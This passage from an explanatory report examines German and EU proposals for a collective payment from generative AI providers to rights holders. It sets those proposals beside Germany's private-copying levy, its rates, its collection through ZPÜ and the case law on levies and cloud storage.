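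Senftleben's version also specifies who would be paid, which the reports on the government's reply leave open. Everyone who belongs to a collecting society would qualify unless they withdraw, so authors would not have to declare anything and the societies would not have to look for hobby bloggers.

### Are collecting societies the right channel?

No individual could calculate the flat payment, so someone has to collect it on their behalf. A songwriter, for example, cannot invoice Suno for her part in a jingle that does not resemble her song. Staats concludes that societies are best placed to administer such a payment and that the law should reserve the claim to them, as it usually does with statutory claims. Senftleben rejects the objection that too many people are entitled for the money to be divided fairly. He argues that societies have long experience with such problems, and that a record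 label that licenses its whole catalogue to an AI company has to divide the income among just as many people.

A statutory claim would also spare the societies from signing supplementary agreements to confirm that they hold the AI rights in each song, which would hardly be manageable for a whole repertoire. GEMA signed such agreements with composers, heirs and publishers before and during the Suno case, which concerned six songs. It had no agreement with one of the three writers of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", which may be why the court awarded damages for only the other four songs.

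Senftleben doubts that societies can compete in the market for training licences. They hold rights in works but often have no copies of them, whereas a publisher can hand over digital files of its books on the day it signs a contract. AI companies may therefore prefer to deal with publishers and labels. This is a serious handicap for a society that sells licences, but it hardly matters for an output payment, because the developer already has the works. If anything, it supports a statutory claim, which would give societies a right to be paid even if they cannot attract customers in the market.

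GEMA has declared an opt-out for its entire repertoire and offers its own licences for AI training. If the government's proposal became law now, GEMA's members would arguably get nothing from it, because GEMA has refused free training on their behalf. For them to be paid, GEMA would have to withdraw the opt-out or let each member decide, and either would reduce the repertoire it can license for training. GEMA therefore has a conflict of interest in advising members on whether to take the common payment.

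Cornelißen points out that the societies have their own interest in the income, and this also deserves some weight when their representatives recommend a model. Under Staats's plan, the societies could take deductions from both training licences and output payments. That does not make his arguments wrong, and he would leave rights holders free to license individually.

Drexl (2025), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, argues that fair pay should benefit authors and not the "copyright industry", but that the rules on collecting societies limit how far a society can ensure this. A society that licenses works must pay the rights holders, who may be publishers or labels, and must pay them according to use. Neither rule suits a payment for output in which nobody can trace the works.

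A claim to payment also does not guarantee money. Deutscher Kulturrat, which supports an output payment to supplement licences, reported in June 2026 that upload platforms had still paid nothing under Germany's 2021 act.

### A tax or a public fund

The state could also collect the money from AI companies directly. Senftleben mentions a tax as one alternative, citing the American copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, and a fund as another, citing Jacques and Flynn.

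A tax would have practical advantages, since tax offices can inspect a company's accounts and do not need to know whose works a developer used. But the income would normally go into the general budget, where authors would have to compete for it with schools and hospitals every year. An EU-wide tax would also need the agreement of all member states, whereas a copyright directive needs only a qualified majority.

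A public fund could direct the money to people who need it. It could pay for new works, or support illustrators and translators who have lost commissions to AI, including those whose works no developer used. If the purpose is to cushion the harm from competing output, a fund fits better than a payment to everyone who allowed free training. But a committee would have to choose among applicants, and it might turn down an author whose works had helped to train every major model.

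Staats opposes restricting the money to social and cultural purposes. Germany has discussed such a restriction before, called the "Goethe-Groschen", for payments on works whose copyright had expired. He argues that those works had no owner left to pay, whereas AI developers train on works that still have owners, who should therefore receive the money. His objection is persuasive if the payment is a price for using works, but less so if it is meant to help people displaced by AI. The government's proposal mixes the two aims, because it charges for competition but rewards permission to train.

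### Switzerland's plans

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, is working on its own reform. Lena Leuenberger of the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property presented the plans in Bern on 26 October 2026, as the lawyer Steiger (2026) reports in *KI und Urheberrecht*. Her example was Globi, a blue parrot from Swiss children's books. Journalists had asked ChatGPT for a new Globi adventure and received an illustrated story in rhyme with the publisher's logo. The publisher believes that this infringes its rights but does not intend to sue. The reform would rest on clear exclusive rights, greater transparency and extended collective licences, which let a society license the works of people who are not its members. It would also address training abroad and missing proof directly, by creating a payment claim against foreign AI providers and shifting the burden of proof from rights holders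 to them. The work is at an early stage, and a public consultation could follow in spring 2027. In their podcast *DAT428 KI und Urheberrecht*, Steiger and Von Gunten ask whether the reform would benefit creators or mainly the companies that exploit their works. Drexl similarly objects that extended collective licences favour whoever currently holds the rights.

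## How does Germany's private-copying levy work?

The price of a new smartphone in Germany includes up to 6.25 euros for composers, writers, film-makers and other rights holders. The manufacturer or importer owes this sum because the law lets the phone's owner copy music, films and texts for private use. Pukas and Staats both borrowed from this private-copying levy for their proposals on AI.

### From the permitted copy to the payment

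Section 53 of the German Copyright Act allows people to copy protected works for private use. Someone who buys a CD may copy it onto a phone without asking anyone. *Urheberrecht / Verwertungsgesellschaften* (2014), a VSMK report for the consumer protection ministers of the German states, explains that the permission does not cover copies from an obviously unlawful source, such as a file-sharing site.

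Rights holders cannot forbid these copies and have no practical way to count them. Sections 54 to 54h therefore give them a claim against the companies that supply the equipment. Under section 54, the maker of a device or storage medium must pay if people use that type of product for permitted copying. The manufacturer owes the same amount for a phone whether its buyer fills it with music or only makes calls.

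Section 54a governs the amount of the levy. The main factor is how much people actually use each type of product for copying, but storage capacity and the spread of copy protection also count. The levy must not burden manufacturers unreasonably, and it must be reasonable in relation to the product's price.

Under section 54b, importers and dealers are liable for the levy alongside the manufacturer, which matters because most phones are imported. A dealer is exempt if its supplier has joined a framework agreement, or if the dealer reports twice a year what it bought and from whom. Under section 54c, schools, universities, public libraries and copy shops owe a separate "operator levy" for running photocopiers.

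The system depends on companies reporting their own sales. Section 54f, reproduced in gesetze.legal's *§ 54f UrhG*, lets rights holders demand to know the type and number of devices a company has sold in Germany. A company that doesn't answer, or gives an incomplete or wrong answer, can owe double the normal rate.

Section 54h allows only a collecting society to make these claims. It entitles every rights holder to an appropriate share, but works that carry technical copy protection do not count when the societies divide the money.

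The duty to pay applies even to devices sold before the collecting societies published a tariff. In *externe Festplatten* (2017), a case about external hard drives, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that both the duty and the amount follow from the Copyright Act itself. An importer therefore cannot refuse to pay because it knew nothing of the charge when it sold its drives. This is hard on an importer that set its prices years earlier, but under the opposite rule the industry would have saved money with every month of delay in the negotiations.

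### From fixed rates to negotiated ones

The levy dates from 1965, when the Copyright Act first gave authors a claim against the makers of recording devices. In 1985 lawmakers extended it to blank media, such as cassettes. They also set the rates themselves, in an annex to the act.

By 2006 the government considered this system too rigid. According to the explanatory part of its Bundestag bill, each new type of device, including scanners, CD burners, printers and PCs, had led to long disputes over whether a levy was due and how much. The old test of whether a device was "intended" for copying suited cassette recorders better than PCs, which have many other uses. Meanwhile, the share of households with a PC had risen from 21.2 percent in 1993 to 61.4 percent in 2003.

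Some of those involved wanted to abolish the levy, arguing that copy protection would soon let rights holders sell each copy individually. The government disagreed because it expected many works to remain unprotected for years, and it pointed out that Universal Music had just dropped copy protection from the CDs of its German artists. It also held that free private copying would violate authors' constitutional right to property. Consumer groups objected to individual billing because it could let companies record what each person listened to and watched.

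The government wanted the levy and individual licensing to coexist, with the levy shrinking as licensing grew. It also made the collecting societies and the manufacturers responsible for setting rates, because they could react to new technology faster than parliament.

A justice ministry draft, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Regelung des Urheberrechts in der Informationsgesellschaft* (January 2006), would have protected manufacturers in two ways. They would have owed a levy only if people used a type of device for copying to a significant extent, and the levy could not have exceeded 5 percent of the sale price. The rules that took effect in 2008 contain neither limit, only a vaguer requirement that the levy be reasonable in relation to the device's price.

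### How a rate comes about

The act contains no figures, so the parties have to find them. The usual steps are these:

1. **Survey.** Market researchers ask people what they copy with a type of device, and how much. Under section 93 of the VGG, the act on collecting societies, a society can ask the arbitration board to commission such a survey.
2. **Negotiation.** The societies negotiate with an association of manufacturers and importers. If they agree, they sign a framework agreement, which the association's members can join in return for a discount.
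3. **Tariff.** The societies publish a price list in the Federal Gazette for companies outside the agreement. Rates in a framework agreement also count as tariffs.
4. **Arbitration.** If a company refuses to pay or the talks fail, the case goes to the arbitration board, which proposes a settlement.
5. **Court.** If the proposal does not end the dispute, the Munich Higher Regional Court decides, and the losing side may be able to take the case to the Federal Court of Justice.

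The collecting societies used a survey from late 2011 to calculate that the average owner of a USB stick copies 677 pieces of music, 541 professional photographs and other pictures, 93 graphics and 66 parts of books over the stick's lifetime. They then raised their rates for USB sticks and memory cards by up to 1,950 percent. But a survey can only estimate the number of copies, and 677 songs could justify a levy of ten cents or ten euros, depending on the value assigned to each copy. Section 54a does not set that value. The societies choose a figure, and the board and the courts review it under the same loosely worded section.

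The surveys are open to question. According to VSMK, each cost about 750,000 euros. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, told the ministers' working group that the researchers questioned people in the street, among other places. Few passers-by could say how many graphics they will copy onto a memory stick while they own it.

The 2008 reform was meant to speed up the process, but for several years it failed to. The working group reported that the societies and the industry had not settled out of court by September 2013, and that artists were receiving almost nothing for private copying. Meanwhile, manufacturers set money aside for claims of unknown size and added it to their prices where competition allowed, so consumers could be paying for a levy that had not yet reached any artist. The group suggested handing the process to an independent committee of rights holders, industry,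 retailers, consumers and politicians, as in France.

### The smartphone's path to 6.25 euros

The dispute over mobile phones went back to devices sold in 2004. By the time of the ministers' report, the societies were asking for between 12.71 and 38.52 euros per phone. The higher figure is 36 euros plus 7 percent value added tax.

In early December 2015, the collecting societies settled with Bitkom. GVL called this a major breakthrough after long and tough negotiations, because its more than 147,000 rights holders would receive money for copying on smartphones and tablets for the first time. The societies then published a matching tariff in the Federal Gazette on 4 January 2016, according to the German Patent and Trade Mark Office (DPMA, 2023). The tariff covers phones sold from 1 January 2008.

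ZPÜ, the joint office through which the societies collect most of the levy, lists the rates for each year since 2008 in its *Gemeinsamer Tarif*. A separate agreement with Bitkom in June 2017 settled the levy for 2004 to 2007, and ZPÜ charges a single rate for those years.

| Year of sale | Consumer phone | Business phone |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | €1.0125 | €1.0125 |
| 2008 | €1.6625 | €1.6625 |
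| 2009 | €2.05 | €2.05 |
| 2010 | €3.6375 | €1.81875 |
| 2011 | €4.6875 | €2.34375 |
| 2012 | €5.275 | €2.6375 |
| 2013 | €5.6625 | €2.83125 |
| Since 2014 | €6.25 | €3.125 |

Ignoring tax, the final rate is about a sixth of the societies' highest demand and roughly half of their lowest. The rate rose between 2008 and 2014, presumably because people were using phones more for music, pictures and video. The consumer rate has stayed at 6.25 euros since 2014.

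Phones sold in 2004 had no levy rate until 2017. ZPÜ's *Mobiltelefone* reports that numerous lawsuits over several years preceded the 2017 agreement, which ended them for the companies that joined. The deadline for joining was 30 June 2017, three weeks after the date of the accompanying tariff. That year the societies also signed an agreement on current phones with a second association, VERE, on the same terms as their agreement with Bitkom.

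The phone tariff covers phones with a media player and a screen of less than seven inches, so a simple phone that can play only ringtones is exempt from the levy.

### What an importer has to do

Members of Bitkom or VERE that join the agreement get a 20 percent discount and pay 5 euros for a consumer phone and 2.50 euros for a business phone. In return, they report their sales to ZPÜ by 15 February and 15 August for the preceding half-year. ZPÜ sends its invoices within six weeks, and payment is due on 30 April or 31 October. A company that reports late can lose the discount for that half-year. Depending on the amount, it must also support its figures with invoice data or a certificate from a tax adviser or auditor.

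Business phones have a lower rate because companies and public authorities buy phones mainly for work. Importers sell many of their phones through shops and often do not know who ends up with them, so they can let ZPÜ estimate the number of business phones from data supplied by the market research firm IDC. ZPÜ multiplies total sales by the brand's share of business customers in the previous year, and then by 0.9.

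If a member sells 100,000 phones of a brand with a business share of 30 percent, ZPÜ counts 27,000 as business phones and 73,000 as consumer phones. The member owes 67,500 euros for the business phones and 365,000 euros for the consumer phones, a total of 432,500 euros. A company outside the agreement would owe 540,625 euros for the same sales. The 0.9 multiplier slightly favours rights holders because it moves 3,000 phones from the lower rate to the higher one.

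### Companies outside the agreement

The rates in a framework agreement do not formally bind importers that belong to neither association, as those importers have often argued. But according to ZPÜ's annual report for 2025, the Federal Court of Justice and the Munich Higher Regional Court treat these rates as an indication of what is appropriate for outsiders as well. A society can therefore cite the agreement, and the importer then has to show why the rate is wrong. No importer or manufacturer has yet done so, and the courts have not settled how much evidence it would take.

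In the 2023 ruling *Pflicht zur Zahlung der Privatkopievergütung bei Lieferung an einen gewerblichen Endabnehmer*, the Munich court accepted the disputed rates as appropriate, based on a framework agreement covering the period from November 2011. It also presumed that business customers use storage media for copying that is subject to the levy unless the seller proves otherwise. The EU Court of Justice has since allowed this presumption in principle. The arbitration board at first took a different approach to outsiders' rates but now generally awards the tariff.

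This practice gives great weight to the first large agreement for a device. Bitkom's members negotiated the smartphone rate, and a small importer that took no part now has little chance of getting a lower one. But the companies that negotiated had a strong incentive to keep the rate down because they would have to pay it themselves, so the importer would need a good explanation of why a lower rate was appropriate for its phones but not for theirs.

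Collection can be slow even with a tariff in place. In one case, ZPÜ wrote to a phone company in March 2018 about sales from 2015 to 2017. The arbitration board at DPMA issued its proposal nearly five years later, in January 2023.

The parties have used the same approach for other products. In *Einigung bei Urheberabgaben für Unterhaltungselektronik* (2019), Bitkom announced rates of 12 euros for televisions, DVD recorders and set-top boxes with a hard disk, and 1.25 euros for televisions and set-top boxes that can record but have no built-in disk. In the same announcement, it demanded an entirely new system.

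### ZPÜ and the separate collection for text and images

The ZPÜ (Zentralstelle für private Überspielungsrechte, the central office for private recording rights) is a partnership of nine collecting societies. Four are GEMA, GVL, VG Wort and VG Bild-Kunst. The other five, GWFF, VFF, VGF, TWF and GÜFA, manage various rights in films, television productions and advertising films.

ZPÜ has no staff of its own. GEMA alone manages and represents it, and GEMA or its subsidiaries do the day-to-day work. ZPÜ spent 8.2 million euros in 2025, or 4.1 percent of its levy income, including 1.9 million euros on lawyers and court cases and nothing on surveys. The arrangement is cheap to run once the rates are settled, but the members also have their own costs before the money reaches an artist.

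Who collects the levy depends partly on the device. ZPÜ collects it on PCs, phones, tablets, hard disks and blank media, including the part owed for copies of text and pictures. VG Wort and VG Bild-Kunst directly claim the levy on photocopiers, printers, scanners and fax machines, which people use to copy pages rather than music.

Office machines are still a major source of levy income for writers. Photocopiers and multifunction devices brought VG Wort 40.4 million euros in 2025, two thirds of its levy income for text. Phones and tablets brought in only 6.1 million. VG Wort also received 3.6 million euros from the operator levy, not counting schools.

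### How much the levy brings in

ZPÜ recorded levy income of 199.1 million euros in 2025, up from 182.1 million in 2024. Phones contributed 77.0 million, PCs and burners 57.4 million, and tablets 42.2 million. All other products, including the hard disks, USB sticks and blank discs that people buy specifically to store copies, together brought in less than 23 million.

The increase of 17 million euros overstates the levy's growth, because about 10 million came from payments for earlier years. More than half of the 2025 total was an estimate, since ZPÜ did not yet have the manufacturers' reports for the second half of the year. At the end of 2025, manufacturers and importers owed ZPÜ 115.8 million euros. It expects its income to fall slightly in 2026.

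The two largest recipients among the societies covered here reported less money, not more:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ZPÜ, levy income | €182.1 million | €199.1 million |
| ZPÜ, payments to its members | €223.5 million | €199.0 million |
| GEMA, levy income | €56.8 million | €50.6 million |
| VG Wort, levy for text | €65.4 million | €60.5 million |
| VG Wort, levy for audio and video | €17.7 million | €15.7 million |

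The second row probably explains most of the difference for music. ZPÜ's payments to its members and GEMA's levy income both fell by 11 percent. GEMA's levy income was 25.4 percent of ZPÜ's payments in both years, which suggests that GEMA records the money when it arrives rather than when manufacturers incur the debt. VG Wort's income for text fell mainly because photocopiers and multifunction devices brought in 3.3 million euros less.

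The rows should not be added together, because GEMA's income and part of VG Wort's come from ZPÜ, and it is unclear from the reports whether ZPÜ's total includes the money it collects for text and images. Two years are too few to show a lasting decline, especially when back payments can change the total by 10 million euros. The levy's dependence on hardware is a more serious long-term concern. Mobile phone sales in Germany fell by 5.5 percent in 2025, and ZPÜ lists changes in consumer habits and technology as both a large risk and a large opportunity.

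### The DIW Econ study

The Federal Ministry of Justice commissioned a review of the system from DIW Econ, an economic consultancy. The 693-page review, *Angemessene Vergütung insbesondere im Bereich Streaming und Plattform-Ökonomie*, appeared on 27 June 2025. It covers both authors' pay in the streaming and platform economy and the reform of payments, including the levy, for uses that the law permits.

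On the levy, the study recommends repair and not replacement. According to Deutscher Kulturrat's *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Kulturrates zur Studie des BMJV* (2026), it rejects three alternatives: paying rights holders out of taxes, introducing a "culture contribution", and a licence model in which publishers and producers would pay authors for the permitted copies. It also advises against a return to rates fixed by statute. Its main proposals are more modest:

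- The operator levy should cover digital copies as well as paper ones.
- Lawmakers could tie rates more closely to the price of a device, for example with a ceiling of 5 percent.
- Companies outside a framework agreement should be able to demand a survey of copying behaviour, and more associations should be able to ask the arbitration board for one.
- A test case procedure could settle disputed legal questions for many companies at once.

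The ceiling would bring back an idea that lawmakers dropped from the 2008 reform. Its effect would vary by product. On a 600-euro phone, 5 percent is 30 euros, almost five times the current levy, so the ceiling would change nothing. On a 10-euro memory card, it would be 50 cents, about half the lowest rate the societies were asking for in the ministers' report. At that time, the arbitration board considered 9 to 19 percent of the price suitable for such cards.

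### Bitkom's criticism and the Cultural Council's reply

Bitkom's members pay the levy, and the association thinks the study gives lawmakers no sound basis for reform. In *BMJV-Forschungsvorhaben*, Bitkom complains that the researchers often repeated the collecting societies' claims without testing them, and did not measure what the present system costs or what a change would cost. It wants an independent follow-up study that seriously considers a tax-funded model and a culture contribution. It rejects any extension of the levy to new uses or new payers, and regards better procedures as second best.

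Bitkom's most substantial objection is that the study does not properly examine how much private copying costs rights holders, or how to convert that loss into euros. This gap has existed since the 2008 reform. A survey may show that someone copied 677 songs, but a listener who moves songs she has already bought from a laptop to a phone would hardly have bought them all again. The ministers' report raised a related concern about consumers, who could pay for a song and then pay a levy on the PC, the phone and the memory card they used to copy it.

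The Deutscher Kulturrat, whose member associations represent people and businesses that receive the levy, welcomes the decision to keep the system. Its statement responds to the study rather than to Bitkom, but the two organisations disagree on most points. The Kulturrat describes the levy as compensation for the harm that permitted copying causes. Bitkom's question about the size of that harm is therefore fair, and the Kulturrat does not offer a figure either.

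The Kulturrat objects that what authors deserve for a copy does not depend on the price of the device that makes it. It says the existing link to the price already cuts rates regularly, and that both sides would still have to commission surveys and argue over them if there were a fixed ceiling. This last point is convincing for expensive devices, where the levy would be below the ceiling anyway, but a clear limit would leave much less to argue about for cheap ones.

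The two associations also disagree about cloud storage. People who once copied music onto a hard disk can now store it on a company's servers, but the levy brings in nothing for those copies. Device makers refuse to pay for them, and the Federal Court of Justice recently ruled that the operator levy in its present form does not cover them. The Kulturrat therefore wants a new claim against cloud providers, which Bitkom opposes, though the Kulturrat admits that lawmakers still have to work out exactly who would owe the money. Without such a claim, the levy becomes harder to justify as copies move from disks to the cloud, and eventually brings in less.

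The Kulturrat suggests that rates from an expired framework agreement continue to apply until the parties or a court set new ones, so that an industry association could not interrupt payments by terminating the contract. It also suggests that the patent office give the arbitration board a second chamber whenever cases pile up, which existing law already permits. Both changes could be made without agreement on what a copy is worth, and they would address delays that have cost rights holders years of income.

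Responses to the study's digression on generative AI also differ. Bitkom considers the subject out of place. It argues that training transforms works so thoroughly that it can't be compared with streaming, and it wants lawmakers to leave the 2019 copyright directive unchanged and rely on voluntary licences. The Kulturrat welcomes the digression and wants lawmakers to make training licences easier to obtain.

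## How far does the comparison with the levy hold, and would the law allow it?

The private-copying levy shows that German law can make companies pay for uses that nobody counts. An output payment would need a similar rule, and Staats models his on section 54 of the Copyright Act, the basis of the levy. But a person who copies a song onto a phone is using a protected work, while a music generator whose jingle resembles no existing song may not be using anyone's work in the legal sense. Most of the legal difficulties with the proposal come from this difference.

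### The two payments compared

| | Private-copying levy | Output payment (German proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Act paid for | Private copying, which the law allows | Generating content that competes with human works |
| Debtor | Makers, importers and sellers of devices and storage media | Providers of generative AI |
| Proof required | People typically use the product for copying | Not yet settled |
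| Link to a particular work | Every copy contains a work, though nobody records which | The output may contain no protected work |
| Freedom to refuse | None, but copy-protected works earn no share | Rights holders can refuse free training, but then get no share |

A collecting society never has to show that a device's owner copied anything. The Munich Higher Regional Court applied this principle in *Urheberrechtliche Vergütungspflicht für Smartwatches* (2025). It looked at how people usually use smartwatches and decided that the levy covers them, even though people use them with phones, which carry their own levy.

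Staats's presumption about training works the same way, which is the main similarity between the two payments. A novelist would not have to find her own book in a data set. The presumption is arguably more likely to be correct for AI, since nobody seriously doubts that language models learned from books, whereas finding out what people store on their smartwatches takes a survey. But it would be unfair to a provider that had trained only on works that are out of copyright, so lawmakers should let providers rebut it.

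There is also a stronger case for charging the AI provider than the phone manufacturer. The manufacturer copies nothing itself. It pays because collecting societies can find it and because it can add the levy to its prices. The AI provider's own system produces the output, and often the same company trained the model. The argument is weaker for a small firm that builds a songwriting app on a rented model.

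Under both the levy and the proposal, rights holders who keep control of a work give up the common payment for it. A songwriter cannot forbid private copying, but her label can put copy protection on a recording, and the protected work then earns nothing from the levy.

The comparison breaks down over the link to a work. A phone's owner copied a particular song, even if no one knows which one. Staats himself finds it hard to say how far AI output still uses its source works when nobody can recognise them. He cites the legal scholar Riesenhuber, who treats such output as a "collective reproduction" of the source works. Staats thinks there are good reasons for this view but does not consider it certain under present law.

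The EU Court of Justice's ruling in Pelham (C-476/17, 2019), which concerned a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk recording, counts against Riesenhuber's view. The Court held that using a sample is not reproduction if a musician has changed it so much that listeners cannot recognise it. The ruling was about record producers' rights, not composers', but it would be strange if the reproduction right covered a jingle with no sample in it and not a sample actually taken from a recording.

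### What the Court of Justice requires of a levy

EU law lets member states permit private copying only if rights holders receive "fair compensation". The Court explained what this means in *Padawan SL v Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España (SGAE)* (2010). Padawan sold blank CDs, blank DVDs and MP3 players. The collecting society SGAE demanded the Spanish levy on them, and a court in Barcelona asked what EU law allowed. The answer contained four rules:

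- The compensation must reflect the harm that the private-copying exception causes authors.
- Because it is impractical to bill private users, states may charge the companies that supply the equipment, as long as these can pass on the cost.
- The law may presume that private buyers use all the functions of a device, including copying, so nobody has to prove that they made copies.
- States may not charge the levy indiscriminately, in particular on equipment that never reaches private users and clearly serves purposes other than private copying.

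These rules cover private copying, so they would not bind lawmakers designing a payment for AI output. They are still the obvious starting point for anyone who presents that payment as a new kind of levy.

The presumption of use would carry over most easily, while the harm rule would be much harder to apply. Under the levy, harm means what authors lose because the law lets people copy without permission. For AI, it would have to mean commissions and sales lost to AI output, and copyright does not normally compensate anyone for competition. Schwarzkopp reports that the government wants rights holders to share in the value that AI creates, which makes the payment more like a licence fee than compensation for harm.

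The levy exists for private copies, so under the rule against indiscriminate charging, business use is a reason not to charge. For AI output, the rule would have to treat business use as a reason to charge, because that use probably does authors the most damage. An advertising agency might otherwise have hired a composer, while a father making a birthday song would not have. The principle that a charge should fall only on products people use for the relevant purpose would still make sense, and it would favour exempting a system that only checks spreadsheets.

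Passing on the cost is also harder for AI providers. In a decision reproduced by Omnilex (2017), the Federal Court of Justice restated the rule that manufacturers, importers and dealers owe the levy only if they can include it in their prices. A free chatbot has no price in which to include it. Its provider could recover the money from subscribers or advertisers, but then some customers would pay for output that others had requested.

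Amazon v Austro-Mechana (C-521/11, 2013) concerned mixed private and business use. Amazon sold blank recording media online to customers in Austria, and the collecting society Austro-Mechana demanded the levy. Austrian law charged the first seller for all such media and offered refunds if buyers did not use them for private copying. The Court accepted this, provided that practical difficulties justified it and that the refunds were effective and not excessively difficult to obtain.

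A similar system could work for AI. A provider cannot know whether a customer will print a generated poem in a magazine or throw it away, so it could pay for a whole category of output and claim refunds for uses that lawmakers had excluded. To get a refund, it would need evidence of how its customers used the output, and collecting that evidence could be expensive and intrusive.

The Court also held in the Amazon case that Austria could pass half of the levy income to social and cultural institutions, provided these really benefited the rights holders and did not discriminate. EU law therefore allows at least part of the levy to be used this way, so Staats's objection to reserving output money for such purposes is one of policy, not law. The Court further held that a seller could not refuse to pay in Austria because someone had already paid a similar levy in another member state, though it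 might be able to reclaim the first payment there. The equivalent for AI would be to charge in the country where the customer uses the service and to require other states to refund any payment for the same output.

A later ruling, Stichting de Thuiskopie (C-496/24), concerned the offline copies that streaming services let their subscribers keep. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Streaming Without Copying*, the Court explained that its earlier levy case law applies where people have and control a copy of a work. Someone who orders a jingle from a music generator usually has no copy of any protected song. This makes it even less likely that a court would treat AI output as private copying.

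### Cloud storage: one EU ruling, two national results

A levy can be disputed when technology changes but the levy's wording does not, as happened with cloud storage. Austro-Mechana sued Strato, a German company that rents out server storage, arguing that Strato owed the levy because its customers stored copies of protected works there. A court in Vienna asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance.

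In *Judgment in Case C-433/20 Austro-Mechana* (2022), the Court held that the private-copying exception covers copies in the cloud and that rights holders must receive fair compensation for them. A state can collect this compensation from the makers of the phones and computers used to upload and download the files, instead of from cloud providers. According to SCC Online, if several devices in one copying process carry a levy, the total may not exceed the possible harm to rights holders.

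The case then returned to Austria, where the Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof, OGH) ruled against Strato in *4 Ob 15/25x* (2025). Austrian law requires payment for "storage media of any kind" put on the market commercially. Strato objected that its customers never received a physical object. The judges held that "media" in everyday language need not be physical, and that renting out cloud space serves the same economic purpose as selling a disk. They upheld an order that Strato disclose its services to private customers in Austria since 1 October 2015. It had 620 customers there, most of them private. The payment will be decided later.

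German courts came to the opposite result. ZPÜ, the joint levy office, had claims against several cloud providers, including Dropbox, and wanted the arbitration board to commission a survey as the basis for a cloud tariff. The board refused in March 2024. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2024), the Bavarian Supreme Court agreed that August because cloud providers do not make, import or deal in storage media. The Munich Higher Regional Court had already held in *Keine Gerätevergütung für Cloud-Dienstleistungen* (2024) that only physical objects count as devices or storage media.

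The Federal Court of Justice confirmed this position on 17 July 2025, as heise's *Cloud services do not have to pay copyright levy* reports. It found no unintended gap in the law that judges could fill, because lawmakers had apparently tied the levy to physical goods on purpose. The court acknowledged that the levy brings in less when people replace hard disks with cloud storage. But only a comprehensive survey of how people copy could show whether rights holders still receive enough. The arbitration board had proposed such a survey, but ZPÜ had not agreed to it.

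If German judges will not extend the levy from hard disks to rented disk space, where people do copy protected works, they are very unlikely to extend it to a music generator, so an output payment needs a new statute. The Austrian ruling helps supporters of the payment more on the question of territory. Strato's data centres were in Germany, but the OGH still held it liable because it offered the storage to customers in Austria. A German statute could likewise cover output that a computer in Virginia generates for a customer in Munich, if lawmakers tied the payment to offering the service in Germany.

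The Court's limit on overlapping levies would also be a sensible rule for AI, because a provider might pay for training licences and then again for output. Staats's answer to the charge of double payment depends on different parties paying for the two uses. Under the government's proposal, the provider would pay for output, and the provider is often also the developer, so that answer would not fully apply.

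### Two closer precedents

Senftleben bases his model on the "single equitable remuneration" for broadcast recordings in Article 8(2) of the EU's 2006 rental and lending directive. This is a closer comparison than the levy in one respect, because a radio station, like an AI provider, supplies the content to the public itself, whereas a phone manufacturer supplies only a device. But a station plays particular recordings and can list them. The rule can therefore guide the form of an output payment, but it does not justify payment when no protected recording is involved.

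Germany's 2021 act on upload platforms gives authors a claim to remuneration that they keep even after signing their rights away. If a composer has given her rights to a publisher that licenses YouTube, she can still demand appropriate remuneration from YouTube, but only through a collecting society. Wolters Kluwer's *The Meek Shall Inherit the Earth* describes "residual remuneration rights" of this type as statutory claims that creators cannot waive. For AI, such a claim would protect an author whose publisher had sold a training licence and kept the income.

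Section 5 of the same act comes even closer to charging for imitation. It already requires platforms to pay authors when users upload caricatures, parodies or pastiches of their works, even though the law permits these uploads. But a parody has to evoke an existing work, whereas the government wants to charge for output in which no existing work is recognisable.

### Three possible legal foundations

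Senftleben says that finding a legal basis for an output payment is harder than designing the payment. Output that copies protected parts of a work would remain illegal under his model, so the payment would mainly cover output that reuses ideas, concepts and styles. Copyright does not protect these, so he offers three ways to justify the payment.

**Payment for the common stock of human works.** His first idea comes from the *domaine public payant* ("paying public domain"), under which people pay to use cultural material that no longer belongs to anyone. Developers have extracted styles and forms from the whole repertoire of human works. Living authors and performers maintain and add to that repertoire, so they could collectively claim a payment when companies exploit it.

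This has the advantage that it openly allows for output that uses only free material. But it does not explain why an AI company should pay for a style that a human composer may imitate without paying. It also fits the German proposal badly. If the claim belongs to all living authors and performers, there is no obvious reason to include record labels or the heirs of dead songwriters. There is also no clear reason to exclude an author for refusing to allow training, since she contributes as much to the common stock as her colleagues do.

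Senftleben's second idea is to give authors and performers a new right in the activation of learned parameters, the numerical values that a system derives from human works. He points out that every prompt makes the system draw on these values again. Unless the model has memorised a work, the parameters represent works only in abstract form and are hardly an infringing copy. Lawmakers could still create the right, which would let its holders claim payment for the activation but not forbid it.

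This foundation ties the payment to something that happens each time a system generates output, even if the company trained its model abroad. The objection is that a right in abstract knowledge drawn from works looks much like a right in ideas, which Article 9(2) of TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, excludes from copyright. Lawmakers could answer that they were creating a separate right alongside copyright, as the EU did for databases in 1996. They would still have to limit it to literary and artistic output, because answering a question about a bakery's opening hours also activates parameters.

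**The three-step test.** Senftleben's third idea applies this test, which international and EU law set for copyright exceptions, to the text and data mining exception:

1. The assessment covers not only lost licence fees for training but also the human work that AI output will displace from the market.
2. Imitating ideas and styles does not conflict with the normal exploitation of works, so the exception passes the second step.
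3. The displacement may still harm rights holders unreasonably under the third step, but lawmakers can reduce the harm to an acceptable level by giving them equitable remuneration.

The Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach in its 1999 "Kopienversanddienst" decision. A public library had copied journal articles and sent them to users. The court considered the service lawful but held that authors must be paid for it through a collecting society, although no provision of the Copyright Act required this. Senftleben therefore thinks that courts as well as lawmakers could derive an output payment from the test. But it would be unwise to rely on the courts, because the same court refused to add a debtor to the levy in its cloud ruling.

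The third foundation fits the government's design best, because the money would go to the people whose works developers can use under the exception. However, Advocate General Szpunar sees no need to read the exception more narrowly because of the test. If the Court of Justice agrees, lawmakers could still choose to require payment, but they could hardly say that the test forced them to.

The other weakness concerns training abroad. The test limits exceptions to copyright, but a developer that trained its model in California under American law did not rely on the European exception, so the payment would have no European exception to balance. The proposal would then lose much of the advantage of charging for output. The government's demand that providers respect EU copyright law wherever they train could close this gap, but only if the EU adopted it as well.

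Of the three, the activation right is probably the best basis for charging all providers alike. It also departs furthest from existing copyright law, so lawmakers would have to defend it as a deliberate choice rather than a clarification.

### Could Germany act alone?

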